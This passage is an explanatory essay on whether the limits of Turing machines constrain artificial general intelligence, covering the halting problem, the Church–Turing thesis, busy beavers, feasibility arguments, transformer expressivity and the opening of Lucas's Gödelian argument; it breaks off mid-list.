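# Does the Turing machine limit artificial general intelligence? The arguments and the proposed extensions

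## Turing machines, the Church–Turing thesis and what a limit on AGI could mean

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, and computer scientists still use it as the standard account of what a computer can do in principle. The model consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape of symbols. Given enough steps, it can calculate anything that a present-day computer can. Turing also proved that no Turing machine can solve certain clearly stated problems.

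Whether that matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends partly on what AGI is. Definitions differ, but a workable one is a machine that can achieve goals across at least as wide a range of tasks as people can. This leaves open whether the machine is conscious or works like a brain. Because the definition compares machines with people, a problem that neither people nor machines can solve is no obstacle to AGI. Turing's result would limit AGI only if people could do something that no Turing machine can. Alternatively, the Turing machine might be a poor description of what an intelligent system does. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for both views, and some have designed more powerful machines on paper.

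### How a Turing machine works

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled his machine on a person doing sums on squared paper. The paper becomes a tape, one square wide and as long as necessary. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states, which serve as its short-term memory. The state and the scanned symbol determine what the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

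Turing's own first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever. It starts on a blank tape in state A.

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | 0 | right | B |
| B | blank | nothing | right | C |
| C | blank | 1 | right | D |
| D | blank | nothing | right | A |

The empty squares between the digits are there for rough notes, which this machine happens not to need.

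An even smaller machine adds one to a number. A row of three 1s stands for the number three, and the machine starts on the leftmost 1. It has a single state and two rules: on a 1, move right; on a blank, write a 1 and stop. The machine passes over the three 1s, writes a fourth on the blank after them and stops. The same rules work for a row of any length, so "add one" is a computable function, meaning that some Turing machine outputs its value for every input after finitely many steps. If the second rule were "on a blank, move right" instead, the machine would run along the empty tape for ever. That is easy to see from these two rules, but with longer programs it can be very hard to tell whether the machine will stop.

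Turing then used a fixed code to turn each table of rules into a whole number. The number for the machine in the table above has 47 digits, and the first ten, 3133253117, encode the first row. A single machine, the universal machine, can read the code of any other machine from its tape and carry out that machine's rules. It keeps a record of the other machine's tape and state, looks up the rule that applies, updates the record and repeats. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, the philosopher Jack Copeland ranks this idea of storing a program in memory, where earlier designs needed rewiring, as Turing's greatest contribution to the digital computer.

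The code gives every Turing machine its own whole number, so there are no more Turing machines than whole numbers. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are more infinite sequences of digits than whole numbers. Most of these sequences therefore have no machine that prints them. This argument shows that uncomputable sequences exist, but it doesn't identify an interesting one.

### A problem that no Turing machine solves

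A natural example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. If it is still running after a million steps, it might stop later or run forever. The following argument rules out a tester that always gives a correct verdict.

1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect tester, H. For any program and any input, H finishes its work and outputs either "stops" or "runs for ever", and it is always right.
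2. Use H to write another program, D. The input to D is the text of some program P. D runs H to find out whether P would stop if P's input were P's own text. (There is nothing odd about this. A program that counts letters can count the letters in its own text.)
3. D then does the opposite of what H predicts for P. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
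4. D is an ordinary program with a text of its own. Run D on that text.
5. Suppose D stops. Then H must have output "runs for ever" about exactly this case, and H was wrong. Suppose instead that D runs for ever. It cannot be stuck inside H, which always finishes, so H must have output "stops", and H was wrong again.
6. D either stops or runs for ever, so H is wrong either way. No perfect tester exists.

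The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it covers a trained neural network on a digital computer as well as a program that someone wrote by hand. But it shows only that no single program can be right about every case. In his paper, Turing made a similar observation about an uncomputable sequence. As far as he knew, people might be able to work out any given number of its digits, but they would eventually need "an essentially new method" to get more.

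The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) attributes the halting problem in this form to the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s. The problem that Turing proved undecidable in 1936 was whether a given machine goes on printing digits for ever. His proof also applies a machine to itself. Suppose a tester could identify the machines that print for ever. One could then build a machine M that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the tester to check whether each is the code of such a machine. For the nth one it finds, M calculates and prints that machine's nth digit. Eventually M reaches its own code. If the tester rejects M, then M moves on to the next number and continues printing for ever, so the tester is wrong. If the tester accepts M, then M has to calculate one of its own digits by first calculating that same digit, so it gets stuck and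 the tester is wrong again. Turing then showed that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. He used this result to give a negative answer to the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which the German mathematician David Hilbert had made famous. No Turing machine can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether the formula is provable.

### Oracles and levels of difficulty

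Some undecidable problems are harder than others, and Turing's oracle machines provide a way to compare them. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with one extra operation, which lets it query a source of answers that it could not compute itself. Turing introduced the idea in his Princeton dissertation (1938), which he published the following year. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can solve Hilbert's decision problem. For any formula, it writes a program that searches through all possible proofs one by one and stops if it finds a proof of the formula. It then queries the oracle once to find out whether that program stops.

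The definition does not specify what an oracle might consist of. Some problems also remain undecidable for machines with an oracle. If H and D in the proof above can both query the halting oracle, the proof still works, so no machine with that oracle can solve the halting problem for machines with that oracle. A stronger oracle would solve that problem, but machines with the stronger oracle would have a harder halting problem that they could not solve.

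The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by how many alternating "there is" and "for all" phrases it takes to state them using checks that a program can always complete. Its lowest levels are shown below.

| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | a check that always finishes | Is this number prime? |
| Σ₁ | there is an n that passes the check | Does this program stop on this input? |
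| Π₁ | every n passes the check | Does this program run for ever on this input? |
| Σ₂ | there is an m such that every n passes | Does this program stop on only finitely many inputs? |
| Π₂ | for every m there is an n that passes | Does this program stop on every input? |

In the Σ₁ example, n is a number of steps, and the check is to run the program for n steps and see whether it stops. In the Π₂ example, m is an input and n is a number of steps. An oracle for halting answers every question in the Σ₁ and Π₁ rows but not all of those below. It decides exactly the problems that belong to both Σ₂ and Π₂. These are also the limit computable problems, for which a program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Turing's original problem, whether a machine prints digits for ever, is harder than halting. It is of the Π₂ kind, since a machine prints for ever if for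 every m there is a step by which it has printed m digits.

The hierarchy is useful in discussions of AGI because it offers one way to make the vague phrase "more than a Turing machine" precise. Someone who thinks that intelligence needs more can say how much more by naming a level of the hierarchy.

### What Church and Turing claimed in 1936

The proofs so far concern Turing machines. Extending their conclusions to calculation in general requires a link between these machines and the ordinary notion of calculating something. Logicians speak of an effective method, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions: it consists of finitely many exact instructions; it produces the result in finitely many steps if carried out without error; a person can, at least in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil; and it requires no insight or ingenuity from that person.

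In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, the American logician Alonzo Church (1936) proposed to identify the "effectively calculable" functions with a class of functions that he could define exactly. Turing independently proposed to identify them with the functions that his machines compute, and then proved that the two classes are the same. The resulting Church–Turing thesis states that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure. The person is an essential part of the claim. In 1936 a "computer" was one of the thousands of people who did calculations for a living.

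Turing's main argument for the thesis is an analysis of how a human clerk calculates. He assumed that the clerk can use only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many some would differ too slightly to tell apart. He also assumed that the clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at once. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. He further assumed that the clerk's attention can shift only a limited distance at each step, that the clerk changes one symbol at a time, and that only finitely many of the clerk's states of mind affect the calculation. Under these assumptions, a machine can reproduce each of the clerk's steps.

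The assumption about states of mind is the one most likely to trouble readers, but Turing showed how to avoid it. In his example, a clerk performs one step, writes a note explaining how to continue, and goes home. The next day the clerk, having forgotten everything, reads the note, performs another step and writes another note. The calculation still gets done, because at every stage the note and the symbols on the paper contain everything it requires, so it doesn't depend on whatever else is in the clerk's head.

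Turing regarded all such arguments as "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and did not think that anyone could prove the thesis. Some logicians now disagree. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, side with Turing but hold that the arguments are enough to establish the thesis. The logician Kurt Gödel admired Turing's analysis but raised a more interesting doubt. He complained that Turing had ignored the fact that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing", so that the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This seems a weak objection to the thesis, since a clerk who follows fixed instructions has no need to develop. But it does draw attention to how little of human thinking the thesis covers. The thesis does not cover devising a new procedure, or noticing that an old one is the wrong one to use.

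### The stronger readings, and whether they are a myth

Many textbooks now state the thesis without mentioning people. In the version that Copeland and Shagrir call algorithmic, every algorithm has an equivalent program in some language no more powerful than a Turing machine. This covers much more than a human clerk's calculations, since researchers now study parallel and quantum algorithms, and even algorithms that slime moulds carry out. According to another version, which concerns efficiency, a Turing machine can do whatever any reasonable computer does without taking vastly longer. The physical Church–Turing thesis extends the claim to every physical device or process, and its truth depends on the laws of physics.

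Turing's analysis of the clerk does not support these extensions. The logician Robin Gandy noticed that the argument relies at crucial points on the calculator being human, for example when it assumes that the calculator writes one symbol at a time. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by John Conway, every cell changes at once and the grid may be of any size. A Turing machine can compute the grid after each change, so the Game of Life is not a counterexample to the algorithmic thesis. But the thesis needs some other support, and according to Copeland and Shagrir, the textbooks give two reasons for it. Nobody has found a counterexample, and many independent attempts to define computability have picked out the same functions. Both reasons are inductive, so they do not prove the thesis.

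Copeland goes further, calling the reading about all machines a myth that has done damage in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* contains several examples. The philosopher Daniel Dennett credited Turing with a proof that the universal machine can compute whatever any computer of any design can compute. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that, by Turing's results, a standard computer with enough time and memory can compute "any rule-governed input-output function". Turing's proof shows only that his universal machine can compute any function that some *Turing machine* computes. A different sort of machine might have a basic operation that no clerk with a pencil could perform.

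In *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, Copeland and Sylvan reject the usual replies. They consider the agreement among the definitions of the 1930s irrelevant, because all of those definitions aimed to capture what a clerk can do, and they discount the record of real computers because engineers modelled those computers on the Turing machine. Copeland and Sylvan conclude that computability is always relative to a set of basic operations and that the set Turing chose in 1936 has no special standing, so they count what an oracle machine does as computation.

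The charge of myth-making is historically open to question. Church's *Review of On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* summarised Turing's criterion by describing a computing machine that occupies a finite space and has working parts of finite size. Church thought that Turing's further restrictions obviously involved no loss of generality, and he mentioned the human calculator as a particular case of such a machine. In a companion review of the logician Emil Post, he equated effectiveness with "computability by an arbitrary machine, subject to restrictions of finiteness", which sounds much like a thesis about machines. In *Machines and Oracles*, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges reports his amazement at a popular article in which Copeland and Diane Proudfoot presented some of Turing's ideas as forgotten, and in 2006 he devoted a paper to whether Church and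 Turing had a thesis about machines.

The logical part of the charge still holds. Whatever Church believed about finite machines, neither he nor Turing proved that a Turing machine can match every possible machine, and an argument about AGI that relies on such a proof is unsound. But the lack of a proof is no reason to expect anyone to build a stronger machine. Copeland and Shagrir themselves know of "not a shred of evidence" that the universe violates even the boldest physical version of the thesis, though they think it is too early to assert that this version is true.

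### Four questions that the debate mixes

In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, on The Brains Blog, a philosopher describes finding an embarrassing sentence in a new encyclopedia of the philosophy of science, in the entry on artificial intelligence published under the philosopher's own name. According to the sentence, if Turing's thesis is correct, stored-program computers "can reproduce mental processes". Copeland calls this mistake the Church–Turing fallacy. The thesis is about what a clerk can calculate, and it does not imply that mental processes are calculations. Sceptics about AGI can make a similar mistake by concluding directly from the halting problem that machines cannot think.

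The halting proof shows that Turing machines cannot compute some functions. Which functions a machine of any kind can compute depends on its basic operations and on whether anyone could build it. Neither point settles much about intelligence. A box that correctly answered every halting question and did nothing else would compute a function that no Turing machine can, but it could not plan a journey.

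*Is intelligence a matter of computing functions?* A machine computes a function by taking an input, working on it, delivering an output and stopping. Copeland points out that plenty of ordinary software does not fit this pattern. The programs that run air traffic control systems and cash machine networks are designed never to terminate, and they keep receiving new input as they run. People also keep taking in new input as they think and act. Someone could therefore accept that no buildable machine computes more functions than a Turing machine and still think that a list of computable functions leaves out what matters about intelligence.

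Computability theory ignores how much time and memory a computation needs. For example, we can check whether a formula of elementary logic is true whatever the truth or falsity of its parts by an effective method, which is to write out every combination in a table. With 300 parts, the table has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so this method is impractical even though the problem is decidable. Hardware may affect efficiency even if it doesn't affect what is computable. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm finds the prime factors of large numbers much faster than the best known methods for ordinary computers, which is why Copeland and Shagrir list it as a possible counterexample to the thesis about efficiency.

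The philosopher John Searle thought Church's thesis trivially implies that a digital computer can simulate the brain, given a precise enough description of the brain as a set of steps. But the thesis is about what a human clerk can calculate by following rules, and it gives no reason to believe that such a description exists or that anyone could find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the claim that Turing machines can simulate all actual physical systems, including brains, as an empirical one. A sceptic could therefore accept every theorem of computability theory and still deny that anyone will ever write a working model of a human mind. Ruling out AGI would require a further argument, because a machine of a different design might achieve as wide a range of goals as people do without modelling a human mind.

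## What undecidability and finite resources forbid

The halting theorem rules out a program that is right about every case, but not one that is right about a particular case. A given program on a given input either stops or runs for ever, so either a program that just prints "stops" or one that just prints "runs for ever" has the right answer. People may never find out which, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a machine is less able to find out than they are.

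### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from whether a program stops to almost any question about its behaviour. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs output, as long as some programs have it and others lack it. No single program can tell, for every program, whether it has that property.

Salvo's *Cannot Compute* gives the example of a checker that tells whether a program will ever print the number 3. Someone with such a checker could use it to find out whether any program P stops. They would write a new program that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints 3. The new program prints 3 if and only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

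Many single cases are easy, such as a program whose first line prints 3. A checker that may answer "don't know" can avoid ever being wrong and still be useful. Rice's theorem implies only that it will sometimes have to give that answer. Programmers can also make programs easier to check by avoiding constructions that are hard to analyse. For example, a program whose loops all run a fixed number of times always stops.

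### Busy beavers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó devised a game that makes the difference between all cases and single cases unusually clear. Every Turing machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, starts on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines never stop. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that does. The following machine reaches that maximum for n = 2.

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
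|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | stop |

The two-state machine starts in state A, writes a 1 and moves right, then writes another 1 and moves left. It moves left past the first 1, writes a third 1 and moves left again. On the fifth step, it writes a fourth 1 and moves right. On the sixth, it reads a 1 in state B and stops. No two-state machine that stops takes more steps, so S(2) = 6.

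No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem for machines that start on an empty tape. It would calculate S(n), run the n-state machine for that many steps, and conclude that the machine never stops if it is still running. But each value of S is a whole number, and people have found several of them, including S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107.

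In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Showing that this is the record required a proof that every five-state machine still running at that point runs for ever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved it. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but many differ only in trivial ways, and a systematic enumeration cut the number to 181,385,789. The collaborators then wrote "deciders", programs that each settle a large family of machines and leave the rest undecided. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the machine's starting configuration, includes no stopping configuration, and cannot be left by following the machine's rules. A machine with such a set runs for ever.

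The deciders dealt with all but 13 machines, for which people had to write individual proofs. One of the 13 starts to repeat itself only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, verified the whole argument in 2024. According to the July 2026 issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate most of the proof for Lean, another proof checker, and that version was complete by 25 July.

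Experts had been too pessimistic about these cases. As Blanchard and colleagues recall, Radó called the four-state problem "entirely hopeless" in 1963, and Allen Brady, who solved it, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Their mistakes are a reason to be cautious about declaring any particular case impossible.

The six-state case is much harder. The current record holder, from June 2025, runs for a number of steps that can be written as a tower of powers, 10 to the 10 to the 10 and so on. The height of that tower is the value of a second tower, whose height is the value of a third, about eight tens high. Quanta Magazine (2025) noted that even the previous record had too many digits to write out with one on every atom in the universe.

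The main obstacle to determining S(6) is proving whether certain machines ever stop, rather than the size of the numbers. One such machine is Antihydra, a six-state machine that researchers singled out in June 2024. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It stops if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so Antihydra almost certainly runs for ever, but nobody has proved it. Anyone who determines S(6) will have to solve this problem, which resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult question about another simple rule for changing numbers.

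Progress on the other six-state machines has been quick. The list of unsolved machines kept by mxdys, the pseudonymous main author of the Coq proof, had 1,064 entries in late July 2026. By 30 October it had 608, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, which counts equivalent machines once. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributed that month's progress largely to the growing use of AI solvers.

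With more states, the machines can encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that stops only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. A 744-state machine stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, is false.

Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in ZF set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics, and stops if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove its consistency from its own axioms, so nobody can prove the value of S(748) from them either. In September 2026 a pseudonymous researcher used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to reduce the number of states to 256, for ZF plus the axiom of choice, and began a formal check of the result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson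 conjectures that even the value of S(20) can't be proved from ZF. This limit applies to any person or machine that reasons from those axioms. Going beyond it requires new axioms and some reason to believe them.

### The lookup-table argument

A function can be uncomputable only if it has infinitely many possible inputs. If it has finitely many, a program can contain a table with the right output for each.

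This matters for AGI because nothing that lives or runs for a finite time receives unlimited input. If an agent's senses deliver at most N bits over its lifetime, there are at most 2^(N+1) − 1 different histories of input, counting the empty one. A table can list what the agent does after each history, and a Turing machine can look it up. If the agent sometimes acts at random, the table can list probabilities, and the machine can use random bits to choose among the actions. So some Turing machine can do everything a person does in a lifetime, and everything that person would have done if life had gone differently.

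The argument works even for halting questions. There are finitely many programs shorter than a million characters, so a finite table of correct answers for all of them exists, and some Turing machine contains it. For any finite exam, then, some Turing machine answers every question correctly. Anyone who claims that people can do something uncomputable must mean what people would do over an unlimited range of cases, which nobody can observe.

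Light and sound vary continuously, which allows infinitely many possible inputs, but eyes and cameras can distinguish only finitely many levels of brightness. The continuous variation would matter only if intelligent behaviour depended on differences too small for any sense organ or instrument to register.

The argument doesn't show that anyone could find the table, store it or build a machine to use it. If one person types 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 30 in an hour's conversation, the table needs an entry for each of more than 10²⁹⁵⁰ possible messages, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The argument also doesn't show that one program could produce the tables for longer and longer lifetimes. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) discusses models of computation with a separate device for each length of input. Such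 a family can solve an undecidable problem because there need not be a program that designs the devices.

Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that a lookup table could in principle pass any conversational test of limited length. He concludes that someone who denies that a computer could pass has to appeal to something else, such as the time and memory it would need.

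### Does the halting problem rule out superintelligence?

A popular argument leaves out these points. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports the claim that Turing's result refutes the technological singularity, the idea that machines will improve themselves until they far surpass people. According to the article, AGI would still be a computing system, so it could not solve every problem, and more computing power will produce faster tools but never an all-knowing mind.

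That is true of an all-knowing mind, but a machine doesn't have to be all-knowing to surpass people. A chess program can beat every human player without playing perfectly. As with AGI, the halting problem would be a limit here only if people could solve cases that machines cannot. The article also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no AI could guarantee the safety of every other AI. That is also right, but human inspectors who follow a fixed procedure couldn't guarantee it either.

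Some writers claim that people judge halting better than programs can. Ewert (2024), in *Programmer*, holds that any "halting detector" we devise will be less powerful than the one in our own minds. An earlier article from the same site, Mind Matters (2021), concedes that people can't decide every case either, since anyone can write a program that searches for the solution to a problem nobody knows how to solve. But it points out that programmers routinely write complex software and are usually right that it will stop. Programmers, however, mostly choose to write programs whose behaviour they understand. The busy beaver machines are a fairer sample because nobody designed them, and programs settled all but 13 of more than 181 million cases. People invented those programs and wrote the remaining proofs, so the record alone doesn't show that computers can settle such cases without human ingenuity.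 But AI systems have since begun to settle six-state machines that the existing programs could not.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) give a more careful result in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They consider an AI checker that looks at a program and answers "always stops", "doesn't always stop" or "don't know", and is never wrong. They construct a program G that takes two inputs, a program P and a record of the checker's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the answer "always stops", G runs P on the same two inputs and outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops at once.

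If the checker never makes a mistake, G always stops, because it only runs programs that the checker has approved. But the checker cannot approve G. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of its approval, and G would have to output something different from its own output. So a person who trusts the checker can prove that G always stops, while the checker has to answer "don't know".

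Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and at human level all at once. Under their strict definitions, an accurate system never makes a false claim, and a system falls short of human level if a person can provably solve even one problem that it cannot. People are not accurate in this sense. More importantly, a second machine that trusts the checker can prove the same thing about G that a person can. The theorem separates a checker from any person or machine that trusts it. Panigrahy and Sharan say explicitly that they do not aim to show a gap between people and AI systems in general.

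William Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book, puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. Only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is uncomputable, and no such argument is as generally accepted as the halting theorem. His opponent in the book, Selmer Bringsjord, has used busy beaver values to argue that minds exceed Turing machines. Rapaport seems right that there is no known logical barrier, but a computable problem can still be infeasible to solve in practice.

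### Computable but not feasible

Computer scientists usually call a method feasible if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, n. They write P for the class of yes-or-no problems that have such a method. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

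The Cobham–Edmonds thesis says that P captures what is feasible. It is named after Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, who independently drew attention to this class in 1965. Ladha and colleagues defend the thesis with arguments modelled on those for the Church–Turing thesis, but they find feasibility much harder to define than computability. P contains some problems for which every method needs at least n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Ladha and colleagues reply that mathematicians construct such problems on purpose, and that methods for problems of practical interest usually need only low powers of n. Ordinary judgements about what is feasible can also mislead. Computing the nth Fibonacci number looks easy, because each number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on is the sum of the previous two, but if n has 40 binary digits, the nth Fibonacci number has hundreds of billions of binary digits.

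Although the boundary is vague, time and memory are more likely than uncomputability to limit AGI, because an agent has to act in time. In *Practical Intractability*, Nayebi (2012) similarly recommends that people who design models beyond the Turing machine stop pursuing uncomputable functions and concentrate on problems that take too long to solve and on computers that interact with the physical world.

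### The "Ingenia theorem"

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to rule out AGI by proving it infeasible, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human cognition is a form of computation, so their argument does not rely on uncomputable functions. They claim that nobody could create human-like AI by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

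They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and can draw as many error-free samples as necessary of situations and what people do in them. The task is to find a program, no longer than a given length, whose behaviour is human-like. The standard is low. If Bₛ is the set of things people might do in a situation s, and B is the set of all possible behaviours, then a behaviour picked at random succeeds with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. Ingenia's program has to beat that by only a small margin, ε(n), where n is the length of the description of the situation. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as the probability of finding one, δ(n), isn't negligible. Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

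The proof connects this task to a problem studied by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. The input is a source of examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing, and the problem is to tell which. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method that always worked. Running it on these examples would produce a program that beat guessing exactly when the labels were predictable, so testing that program would quickly solve the problem. But Hirahara had shown that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists.

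Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They regard assuming ideal conditions as a strength of their argument, since real engineers have worse data and fewer methods and should find the task even harder.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of the data changes during the proof. The samples at first show human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one whose labels come from a secret code. The theorem therefore shows that no feasible method can learn from every such source, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the sources that are hard to learn from.

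To illustrate this, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that computers cannot feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which they learned to do more than a decade ago. It would also show that they cannot learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Neural networks succeeded on ImageNet because their design suited natural images, which have a lot of structure. Human behaviour has structure too; for example, a person playing chess nearly always makes legal moves.

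Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by pointing out that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including cryptographic ones. People use pen and paper to carry out long algorithms, and data that include the intermediate steps may be much easier to learn from. If the data leave those steps out, the learning problem may be hard, but it is no longer natural or interesting.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about AGI. The theorem resembles the halting theorem in ruling out only a single method that works on every case, and human behaviour may be one of the easier cases. The proof gives Ingenia perfect data, but that doesn't make up for the added difficulty of having to succeed on every source. The theorem also doesn't by itself establish the forecast about the next few decades, because NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows as inputs get longer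 and doesn't give a number of years for situations of the size people face. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is feasible to learn, only that nobody has proved it infeasible.

### What language models can compute

Researchers have obtained more specific results for language models, most of which are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that passes text through a fixed number of layers and then outputs one more token, a word or part of a word. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once. When a question is longer, the model must therefore process more text with the same number of layers.

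William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out what this implies in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They assumed that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only slowly, with the logarithm of the text's length. A single pass can then solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by fixed-depth circuits with a feasible number of components, some of which can take majority votes. TC⁰ includes multiplication and sorting but, if a widely held conjecture is right, excludes some tasks that seem to need one step after another, such as tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

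A model that writes down intermediate steps can get around this, because it reads each new token back in and makes another pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough to track the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. They also showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer can track the cups in a single pass if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

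Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved in *Constant Bit-Size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) that a transformer of fixed size, given unlimited steps, can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is long enough. The context window is the amount of text the transformer can take into account at once, and it must hold the contents of the machine's memory. Real context windows are finite, as is the memory of every real computer. Such theorems establish that suitable settings of the network exist, but for most tasks only experiments can show whether training will find them.

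## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds exceed machines

The best-known argument that people can do something no Turing machine can starts from a theorem about arithmetic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher John Lucas used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody could build a computer with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

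### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of a precisely defined language, axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A program must be able to check whether a proposed proof follows the rules. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which deals with adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never yields proofs of both a sentence and its negation.

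Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to every consistent formal system F that includes PA. For each one there is a true sentence about whole numbers that has no proof in F. Feferman, in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, outlines how Gödel found it:

1. Give every symbol, sentence and proof of F its own code number.
2. The relation "n is the code of a proof of the sentence with code m" is now a relation between numbers. A program can check it, and the language of arithmetic can express it.
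3. Construct a sentence G that is equivalent, provably in PA, to the statement that no number is the code of a proof of G in F.
4. Suppose F contained a proof of G. The proof would have a code number, and F could verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of G. F would then also contain a proof of G's negation, so it would be inconsistent.
5. So if F is consistent, there is no proof of G in F. But that is what G states, so G is true.

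The second theorem follows because PA is strong enough to reproduce this reasoning. F therefore contains a proof of "if F is consistent, then G". If it also contained a proof that F is consistent, the two together would give a proof of G, but F contains no such proof. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

A stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is consistent. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) gives the example of second-order arithmetic, which covers sets of numbers as well as numbers and proves that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. Proving that second-order arithmetic is consistent requires a still stronger system, and so on.

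Gödel's theorem applies to machines because every formal system corresponds to a Turing machine that prints its theorems, and every machine that prints sentences corresponds to a formal system. Whether a system is consistent is also a halting question, because a system is consistent exactly when a search for a contradiction in it never halts. The 748-state busy beaver machine runs a search of this kind.

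### Lucas's argument

Lucas argues roughly as follows:

1. A machine operates by definite rules on definite starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that is an adequate model of the mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is then a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true.
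4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
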